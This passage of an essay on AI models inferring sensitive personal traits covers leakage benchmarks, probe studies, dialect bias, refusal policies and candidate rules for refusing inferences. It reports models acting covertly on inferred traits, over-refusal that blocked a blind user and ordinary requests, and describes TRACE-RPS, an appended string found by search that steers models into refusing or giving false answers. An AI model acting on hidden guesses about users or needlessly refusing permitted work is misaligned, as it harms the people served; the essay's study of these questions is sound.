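L is 1 if the guesser names the attribute after reading any one of five versions of the reply, and 0 otherwise. The table counts only the guesser's first guess. The privacy instruction told the assistant not to overshare and to include only details that the recipient needed.

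| Model | Names the attribute | Guesser infers it | Names it, with privacy instruction | Guesser infers it, with privacy instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

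With this short instruction, four of the five models almost never named the attribute, and the models did their tasks nearly as well as before. But the guesser could still often work it out, succeeding in 16.2% to 37.4% of cases when given three guesses instead of one. GPT-6.1 Sol named the attribute less often when it could reason for longer, but the guesser's success rate with the privacy instruction stayed between 21% and 25%.

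These figures are worst cases. A real assistant sends one reply, but the guesser had five in which to find a clue. If each reply leaked independently, a rate of 21% over five replies would mean less than 5% for each. Replies to the same request tend to resemble each other, so the true rate for a single reply is somewhere between those two figures. The guesser was also told to look for secrets, whereas a hotel clerk is not. Huang and colleagues chose attributes that affect how people eat, travel or spend, so other attributes might leak less.

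The researchers counted a reply as naming an attribute only if it contained a word from a fixed list, such as "diabetes" or "Jewish". A message about carrying insulin on board or keeping kosher therefore counted as leaving a clue, although most readers would think it disclosed the attribute. This narrow definition explains part of the gap between the columns. Other clues were subtler, such as asking for an aisle seat and fully cooked food when the traveller was pregnant.

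Huang and colleagues suggest several remedies but didn't test them. The assistant could ask whether the room has a fridge without saying why, or show the user a risky message before sending it. A second model could rewrite the message. The assistant could also hide from itself any records the task doesn't require, which would be data minimisation within a single program. This last remedy should work best, since a model can't hint at what it hasn't read. But without the diabetes records, the assistant would also have no reason to ask about a fridge.

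### Acting on a guess without stating it

InferPriv shows that a model can leave a fact unmentioned and still act on it. One variation suggests that the same is true of facts the model has to infer. Most of the original records named the attribute, so the researchers removed the names and left, for example, a list of tax-deductible medical supplies. With the privacy instruction, this barely changed the guesser's success rate, which went from 21.0% to 20.6%. The assistant may have inferred that the user had diabetes, or it may just have copied the word "insulin" from the list. Without the privacy instruction, however, it occasionally named an attribute whose name had been removed from its memory, so it must have inferred that attribute.

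Researchers can also look for such conclusions inside a model. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, studied Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. They generated conversations with imaginary users of known age, gender, education and social class, and recorded the model's internal activity as a list of numbers, x. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates a trait from that activity:

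P(trait) = σ(w · x + b)

Here w holds a weight for each number, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. The probes worked well, so the model's internal activity carried information about who it was talking to, although nobody had asked it to guess.

That alone doesn't prove the model uses the information. To test this, Chen and colleagues shifted x during a conversation in the direction that a probe associated with a given trait, and watched how the answers changed. In one case, a user asked how to get from Boston to Hawaii. The unaltered model offered direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted x in the direction associated with low social class, the model claimed there were no direct flights.

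The experiment shows that such a representation can influence an answer, and that the user may have no way of noticing. It doesn't show how often this happens to real people, because the researchers set the representation by hand, the conversations used to train the probes were artificial and the model is now old. Refusal is still a limited safeguard, because the model can decline to guess a user's income and then recommend a cheaper flight based on its representation of that income.

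Behavioural studies suggest that the size of the effect depends on the cue and the task. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave several language models a statement by an imaginary murderer and asked them to choose between life imprisonment and death. The models chose death in 27.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and in 22.8% when it was in standard American English, although nobody had mentioned race. When asked directly about Black people, the more recent of these models gave fairly positive descriptions, so training had improved what they said about race more than how they reacted to dialect.

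The OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) found much less cause for concern in ordinary conversations. It compared ChatGPT's answers to users whose names suggested different genders or races. The overall quality was the same, and less than 1% of the differences between answers reflected a harmful stereotype. Another language model made these judgments, which matched those of human raters less often for race than for gender.

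### Posts that make a model refuse

If developers don't make their models refuse, writers can try to make the models refuse themselves. Yan and colleagues built TRACE-RPS, a tool people can run on a text before posting it. The first half, TRACE, rewrites the text. It finds the words that matter most for a guess about the writer by using a language model's attention, which is the weight the model gives to each word while reading. It also has a model explain step by step how it would reach that guess. Another model then rewrites the revealing parts, and the process repeats.

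The second half, RPS, adds a short string to the end of the text without changing the writer's words. The tool searches for a string that makes a model likely to begin its answer with a refusal when someone asks it about the writer. For models that tend to answer anyway, a variant steers them towards a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman.

On open models, the full tool cut the accuracy of inference from around 50% to below 5%. This is a large effect, but it measures how models respond and is only weak evidence of how much the text reveals. Guessing a writer's gender by coin toss is right about half the time, so a score near zero on such a trait must come from refusals or wrong answers. The string has no effect on human readers. The variant that produces wrong answers can also harm the writer by attaching a false label to her.

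Searching for a suitable string requires access to the probabilities a model assigns to its next words. For closed models such as GPT-4o, Yan and colleagues could therefore use only the tool's rewriting half, which also reduced accuracy, but by less. The tool can't help with posts a person published years ago or with what friends write about them.

### Other models and simpler tools

Someone who gets a refusal from one model may get an answer from another. In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both declined to identify Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, in a photograph, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model Qwen 2.5-VL named them both. People can also get around a single model's refusals.

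Rules are weaker still for open models, which people can download and run on their own computers. Meta's licence for Llama 4 bans inferring private information, but Meta can't see what someone does with a copy. Users can also train their copies further, which may weaken the model's refusals.

Many group inferences don't need a language model. Kosinski and colleagues predicted sexual orientation from Facebook likes with an ordinary regression, and Target scored shoppers on how likely they were to be pregnant years before today's chatbots existed. Such programs only calculate a score, so they can't refuse a request. Refusals by language models matter most against people who lack the data or the skill to build a classifier, such as a suspicious employer or a jealous ex-partner, and do little to stop data brokers, who have both.

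### Work that refusals block

Broad refusals also hinder people with good reasons to ask. In July 2023, Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reported that OpenAI was holding back the analysis of faces, partly because some places require consent to use biometric data. Kashmir Hill described the effect on Jonathan Mosen, a blind man who used the model through an app that describes pictures. The app at first told him what people looked like, but then began to obscure their faces for privacy reasons, so he lost information that any sighted person would have had.

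Checks for discrimination often depend on inferring a sensitive attribute. Meta estimates its users' race to find out whether housing ads reach everyone, and experts in voting rights cases estimate the race of voters from their names and addresses. OpenAI's ban on "inferring sensitive attributes" would seem to cover both practices if they involved its models, although the company can grant exceptions to approved partners. Anthropic writes some exceptions into its policy, including journalism, content moderation and analysis of aggregated or anonymised data.

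OpenAI counts some refusals as errors. Its *Model Spec* gives examples of bad behaviour that include a model declining to give the office phone number of Toronto's mayor and another refusing, on privacy grounds, to list estate agents in a Texan town. In both cases, it is clear from the request that the information is meant for the public. A request to estimate the ethnicity behind 10,000 surnames is harder to judge, because an auditor looking for discrimination and a landlord planning to discriminate could type the same words.

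## What should a model refuse to infer?

A developer who wants a model to estimate ethnicity for an auditor, but not for a landlord who plans to discriminate, needs a rule about when to refuse. There are four main candidates:

1. Under the attribute rule, the model doesn't guess anything on a list of sensitive traits. The list is easy to apply, and exposing such traits can do serious harm.
2. Under the evidence rule, the model makes no guess that the cues don't support. This keeps it from passing off a stereotype as an observation.
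3. Under the use rule, the model makes no guess that would feed a harmful decision. Much of the harm from group inference comes from what people do with a guess.
4. Under the context rule, the model makes no guess that breaks the norms under which someone shared the cue. People tell a doctor things that they wouldn't tell an employer.

The table applies each rule to seven requests. All its verdicts, including those in the last column, are original analysis. They are for cases where the cues are informative and users tell the truth about who they are and what they want. The list of sensitive traits is the GDPR's, which covers health (and so pregnancy), religion and ethnicity, but not age or home address. Bold marks a response that differs from the best one.

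| Request | Attribute | Evidence | Use | Context | Best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A user asks what her own chats reveal about her | **Refuse in part** | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| A doctor asks for likely diagnoses | **Refuse** | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| An employer asks whether an applicant is pregnant | Refuse | **Answer** | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
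| A stranger asks where a photographed person lives | **Answer** | **Answer** | Unclear | Refuse | Refuse |
| An auditor estimates ethnicity to detect lending bias | **Refuse** | Unclear | Answer | Unclear | Answer, in totals only |
| A service estimates age to protect children | Answer | Unclear | Answer | Unclear | Answer, if users can correct it |
| A campaign asks which named voters are probably religious | Refuse | **Answer** | Unclear | Refuse | Refuse |

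The campaign is the most debatable case, since it may only want to send churchgoers a relevant leaflet. But the voters haven't told the campaign about their religion, the list would be wrong about some of them, and somebody could later use it against them. The campaign can still ask its supporters about their faith.

### Where a list of traits fails

The attribute rule leads to the wrong response in four of the seven cases. A doctor can't work without guesses about health, and a user who asks about herself poses little threat to her own privacy. The rule also lets the stranger get the address, which is what a stalker most needs. Adding addresses to the list would fix that case, but no list of attributes can separate the doctor from the employer, because both are asking about health.

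Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) argue in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that the type of information still matters to privacy, along with who sends and receives it and the purpose it serves. They describe a growing belief among scholars that AI can infer "everything from everything", which would make it pointless to protect particular categories of data. They reject this conclusion, partly because many of the inferences are weaker than they look.

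### How much evidence is enough?

Engelmann and Nissenbaum also make a good case for the evidence rule. They criticise "conceptual overfitting", or forcing a complex idea onto whatever data are available. In one of their examples, researchers paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, then trained a model to tell the "depressed" workers from the "healthy" ones by the colours in their social media photos. A clinician would combine such a questionnaire with interviews, examinations and the patient's history. At best, the model had learned to predict a questionnaire score, so it would be wrong to present its output as a diagnosis.

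The evidence rule doesn't protect privacy when the evidence is good. If an applicant's posts make it obvious that she is pregnant, the rule doesn't stop the model from telling the employer.

It is also hard to say how much evidence is enough. Engelmann and Nissenbaum ask whether a model needs to be right 55%, 78% or 99% of the time, and admit that they can't tell. One reason is that the answer depends on how the inference is used. A doctor wants to hear about a 2% chance of a blood clot in the lung, because missing it could kill the patient, but even a 90% chance that an applicant is pregnant is no reason to tell the employer. This is why, under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences, an inference would have to be acceptable for the particular decision as well as reliable.

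The auditor's case is unclear for a different reason. A surname may be weak evidence about one borrower, while 10,000 surnames together support a fairly good estimate of how many borrowers belong to each group. A rule requiring strong evidence about each person would make a model refuse to produce an estimate that is reliable overall.

### Judging by use

The use rule leads to no clear mistakes in the table, but only because we assume users are honest. Even then, it does not settle two cases. The stranger with the photograph may give no reason, and someone could use a list of religious voters either to invite them to a debate or to discourage them from voting.

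The rule also covers only harm that comes from a decision. If someone finds out, out of curiosity, where a woman lives or that she is pregnant, she has lost control over who knows it, even if that person never acts on the information.

### Contextual integrity

The context rule is based on a theory that Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Even a critical article, *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, calls it perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

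According to the theory of contextual integrity, privacy requires information to flow in ways that fit the setting, such as health care, education or politics, so information doesn't have to be kept secret to be private. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow by five parameters: the subject of the information, its sender, its recipient, its type, and the terms on which it is shared. When a patient tells her doctor about her nausea in confidence, she is both subject and sender, the doctor is the recipient, the symptom is the information type, and confidentiality is the term. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the recipient and the terms have changed, and the flow breaks the norms of health care.

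Inference changes the type of information, so the result needs its own assessment, whatever the rules for the original data. Nissenbaum rejects the assumption, often made by companies, that if they may hold some data, they may also hold whatever follows from them. On that assumption, a shop that may keep receipts may also work out who is pregnant. She points out that nobody would defend a bomb on the grounds that its ingredients, fertiliser and diesel fuel, are harmless enough to sell. An applicant sends an employer her CV so that he can judge whether she can do the job. If he infers from it that she is pregnant, he gains health information that she would normally decide when to share.

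The auditor's request is harder to judge because it departs from an established norm. Borrowers gave their names to get a loan, and American lenders usually aren't allowed to ask about race, let alone estimate it. Nissenbaum favours established norms by default but allows a new practice to override them. She judges the new practice first by the interests of the people affected, then by ethical and political values, and finally by the purposes of the setting. Fairer lending is a strong argument on all three counts. But careful people can weigh these considerations differently, so the theory doesn't guarantee a single answer.

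Age estimation poses a different problem, because there is no settled norm for what a company may conclude from the hours when someone is online. Nissenbaum concedes that it may be impossible to find an established norm for new kinds of data. She is also increasingly persuaded that her theory needs a sixth parameter, covering how the recipient uses the information. Adding it would bring the context rule closer to the use rule.

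A model also has to apply the theory consistently. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes that models' judgments about these norms change with small variations, so two people who ask nearly the same question may get different answers. Developers also need to know what the norms are. *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025) criticises researchers for using laws or crowdsourced preferences in place of norms, without considering the purposes the norms serve.

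### What users think of guesses about themselves

The first request in the table has the most direct evidence. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, who exported their chat histories into a tool the researchers had built. The tool first collected facts from each person's messages, then drew conclusions that went beyond those facts. In the paper's example, a user asks for help with a sick note and mentions that she can still send a client some work that evening. The tool infers that she may feel pressure to work while ill.

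Each participant rated 12 inferences, except one who rated 11, for a total of 215. Participants chose half of the inferences because those stood out to them, and the tool chose the other half because it had scored them as especially sensitive.

Most of the 18 people were more curious than upset. Their average comfort with the inferences was 4.0 out of 5, and they rated 77% of them as accurate. Still, 14 people were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Average comfort was 1.74 for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, and 3.17 for those that were intrusive but expected.

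Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inaccurate inferences and 15 accurate ones. In one of the inaccurate cases, a participant had pasted a job description into a chat, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. One of the accurate inferences concerned legal records related to gender identity. Participants also considered 23 of the 166 accurate inferences not useful for the system to know. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

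Comfort also varied with who would use the inference and for what purpose. It averaged 3.75 if the AI company used the inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to choose ads, and 2.34 if other companies' tools used it to act on the person's behalf. Monteiro and colleagues paired each recipient with only one purpose in these questions, so it is unclear from the ratings which mattered more.

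Participants wanted to correct or remove wrong inferences, and to keep some accurate ones while limiting who could use them. Some wanted inferences to expire when a task was finished, or wanted the company to ask before sharing anything. Seeing the messages behind an inference helped participants decide what to do about it. Monteiro and colleagues therefore propose letting users accept or reject an inference when the system draws it, correct or restrict it later, and approve each recipient and purpose. They think banning whole categories would go too far. On average, participants welcomed inferences about interests most and those about relationships least, but their reactions varied a lot within each category.

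These results support letting a model tell people what their own chats reveal. But the study had only 18 participants, most of them young and knowledgeable about AI, and anyone who dreaded such a tool was probably less likely to volunteer. The tool also only approximates what a commercial assistant might infer. And since each participant was both the user and the target person, the study didn't measure how people feel when somebody else asks about them.

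### Estimating ethnicity to find discrimination

The strongest reason to infer a sensitive attribute without the person's knowledge is to detect discrimination. American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but also generally bars them from recording applicants' race for loans other than mortgages, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. Anyone checking those loans for discrimination therefore usually has to estimate race, typically from surnames and addresses.

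Such estimates can reveal disparities, as they did in US tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't know taxpayers' race or use it to decide whose returns to audit. Researchers used names and neighbourhoods to estimate the chance that each taxpayer was Black, and checked the method against North Carolina voter records, according to Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers*. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. A model that refused to estimate race would not have protected anyone from these audits and would have made the disparity harder to discover.

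Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 personal loans from an American online platform, using race and gender estimated from names. If a lender judges risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn roughly the same return. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, less than loans to white, Hispanic or Asian borrowers, so Black borrowers apparently got relatively good terms. Coots and colleagues traced both gaps partly to errors in how the platform estimated risk. Including race and gender in the lender's model could correct these errors, but the researchers say it would violate fair lending laws.

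Estimated race can also give misleading results. Suppose white borrowers pay €100 in fees on average and Black borrowers pay €140. A surname method recognises 60% of the Black borrowers. Of the people it labels Black, 80% are Black, and of those it labels white, 95% are white. If its mistakes have nothing to do with fees, the averages are:

- labelled Black: 0.8 × €140 + 0.2 × €100 = €132
- labelled white: 0.95 × €100 + 0.05 × €140 = €102

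The gap appears to be €30 instead of €40. But the mistakes may well be related to fees. If the method mainly identifies Black borrowers in segregated areas, who pay €160, and misses those elsewhere, who pay €110, the averages become €148 and €100.50, and the gap appears to be €47.50. Xin and colleagues found both kinds of distortion when they compared estimated race with self-reported race in data on car insurance prices. An auditor should therefore test the method on people whose ethnicity is known, as the tax researchers did.

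In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that predicting gender always restricts people's ability to define their own gender, and harms transgender and nonbinary people in particular. They still accept some predictions for measuring discrimination, as long as the results describe groups and not individuals. If a recruiter discriminates on the basis of first names, for instance, the relevant gender is the one that the name suggests to the recruiter. Dong and Wang would allow such estimates only if they bring benefits that no reasonable alternative can provide, and if auditors keep the harm as small as possible.

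They also warn that the surname method, which researchers developed to study health care, can be used to target ads at individuals. A model can reduce this risk by giving the auditor only totals. It doesn't even have to label anyone, because it can count each borrower in proportion to the estimated probability. Someone with an 85% chance of being Hispanic counts as 0.85 of a Hispanic borrower. If pᵢ is that probability and yᵢ is 1 for a refused loan and 0 otherwise, the estimated refusal rate for Hispanic applicants is

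Σ pᵢyᵢ / Σ pᵢ

This method can still misstate a gap, but the auditor never sees a guess about a named person.

Such audits now carry less legal weight in the United States. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the main law against credit discrimination, adopted a rule ending its use of statistical evidence of unintended bias under that law, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig considered it unclear whether courts would agree with the bureau's reading. Insurance is moving in the opposite direction. Xin and colleagues report that New York, and Colorado in a draft rule, both contemplate tests that use inferred race.

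### When the model can't check who is asking

In practice a model can seldom verify that an auditor is an auditor, which weakens the use rule in particular. But it doesn't always need to know. Let p be the chance that the person asking means harm, H the harm from answering such a person, and B the benefit from answering an honest one. Refusing does more good than answering if

p × H > (1 − p) × B

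Suppose 2% of the people who ask where a photographed stranger lives are dangerous, and the harm they could do is 1,000 times the benefit to an honest user. If that benefit counts as 1, the expected harm per request is 20 and the expected benefit is 0.98, so the model should refuse even though 98% of the requests are innocent. Now suppose 30% of the people who claim to be doctors are lying. Most of them are probably patients asking about their own symptoms, and the answer might do them little harm. If that harm counts as 1 and the benefit to a real doctor is 5, the expected harm is 0.3 and the expected benefit is 3.5, so the model should answer.

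These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. The comparison also assumes that the person can't easily get the answer elsewhere. If another model will help, a refusal prevents less harm. Still, the comparison shows that a false claim matters mainly when someone could use the answer to do serious harm.

When an answer could be dangerous, the company that builds a service on the model can do some of the checking of users. For example, a bank can confirm who its auditors are and tell the model in its standing instructions to return only totals. This is more reliable than asking users to state their purpose, although asking may deter a few people and leaves a record if they lie.

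### Group statistics and named people

Refusing to infer something about a person can be almost pointless if the model gives a true statistic about that person's group. If a model states that 30% of the buyers in the health study had the condition, a shopkeeper can apply that figure to a particular customer. Withholding it would deprive everyone else of medical knowledge. The model can, however, add that the other 70% did not have the condition, which makes it harder to treat the customer as a likely case.

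A refusal achieves more when the inference would be hard to make without the model. Nobody can look up the chance that the author of 300 particular comments is gay, because estimating it means weighing many weak cues together. A refusal also achieves more when the request covers many people, since a campaign worker could guess the religion of a few neighbours but not of 100,000 voters.

People can also disguise a question about one person as a question about a group. An employer might ask what share of recently married 31-year-old women who ask about parental leave are pregnant, when only one applicant fits the description. If the conversation makes this clear, the model should treat the question as a request to guess whether she is pregnant. The employer can avoid this by starting a new conversation and not mentioning the applicant, but he then gets a figure for women in general that doesn't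 take into account the other cues about her.

### A combined rule

No single rule gives the best response to all seven requests, but a combination does. Like the table, it is original analysis, and it has four parts:

1. The model may draw conclusions about a person if she asks for them herself, or if she shared the cues so that the recipient could draw that kind of conclusion. This covers the user and the doctor.
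2. Otherwise, it refuses to guess a listed trait of an identifiable person, or to work out who or where she is. This covers the employer, the stranger and the campaign. Everyday guesses, such as what present a friend would like, remain allowed.
3. A company can get an exception for a declared use that protects people, if it limits the output to what that use needs. The auditor gets only totals. The age service doesn't strictly need an exception, since age isn't on the list, but it should get only an age band, use it only for protection and let adults correct mistakes.
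4. Whenever the model answers, it says how strong the evidence is and doesn't go beyond it.

The second part must also cover acting on a guess, because a model can do so without stating it. For example, a model that ranks job applicants for an employer should not rank a woman lower, without saying so, because she seems to be pregnant.

This combination has drawbacks. A family looking for a missing relative may have only a photograph of her, and the model would refuse to infer from it where she lives. An employer can paste in an applicant's messages and claim to have written them. The first part also requires judgments about context that models don't yet make consistently.

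The exception for audits favours large organisations. A bank can arrange to examine its own lending, while a tenants' group that suspects a landlord of discrimination may have no contract with the developer and no lawyer to negotiate one. The developer could instead give anybody ethnicity totals for lists of at least 1,000 names. But a landlord could then submit 1,000 names, add one applicant, submit the list again and compare the totals. Adding random noise to the totals, as in differential privacy, would hide the difference and barely affect an honest audit, but the landlord could still guess the applicant's ethnicity from her surname on his own.
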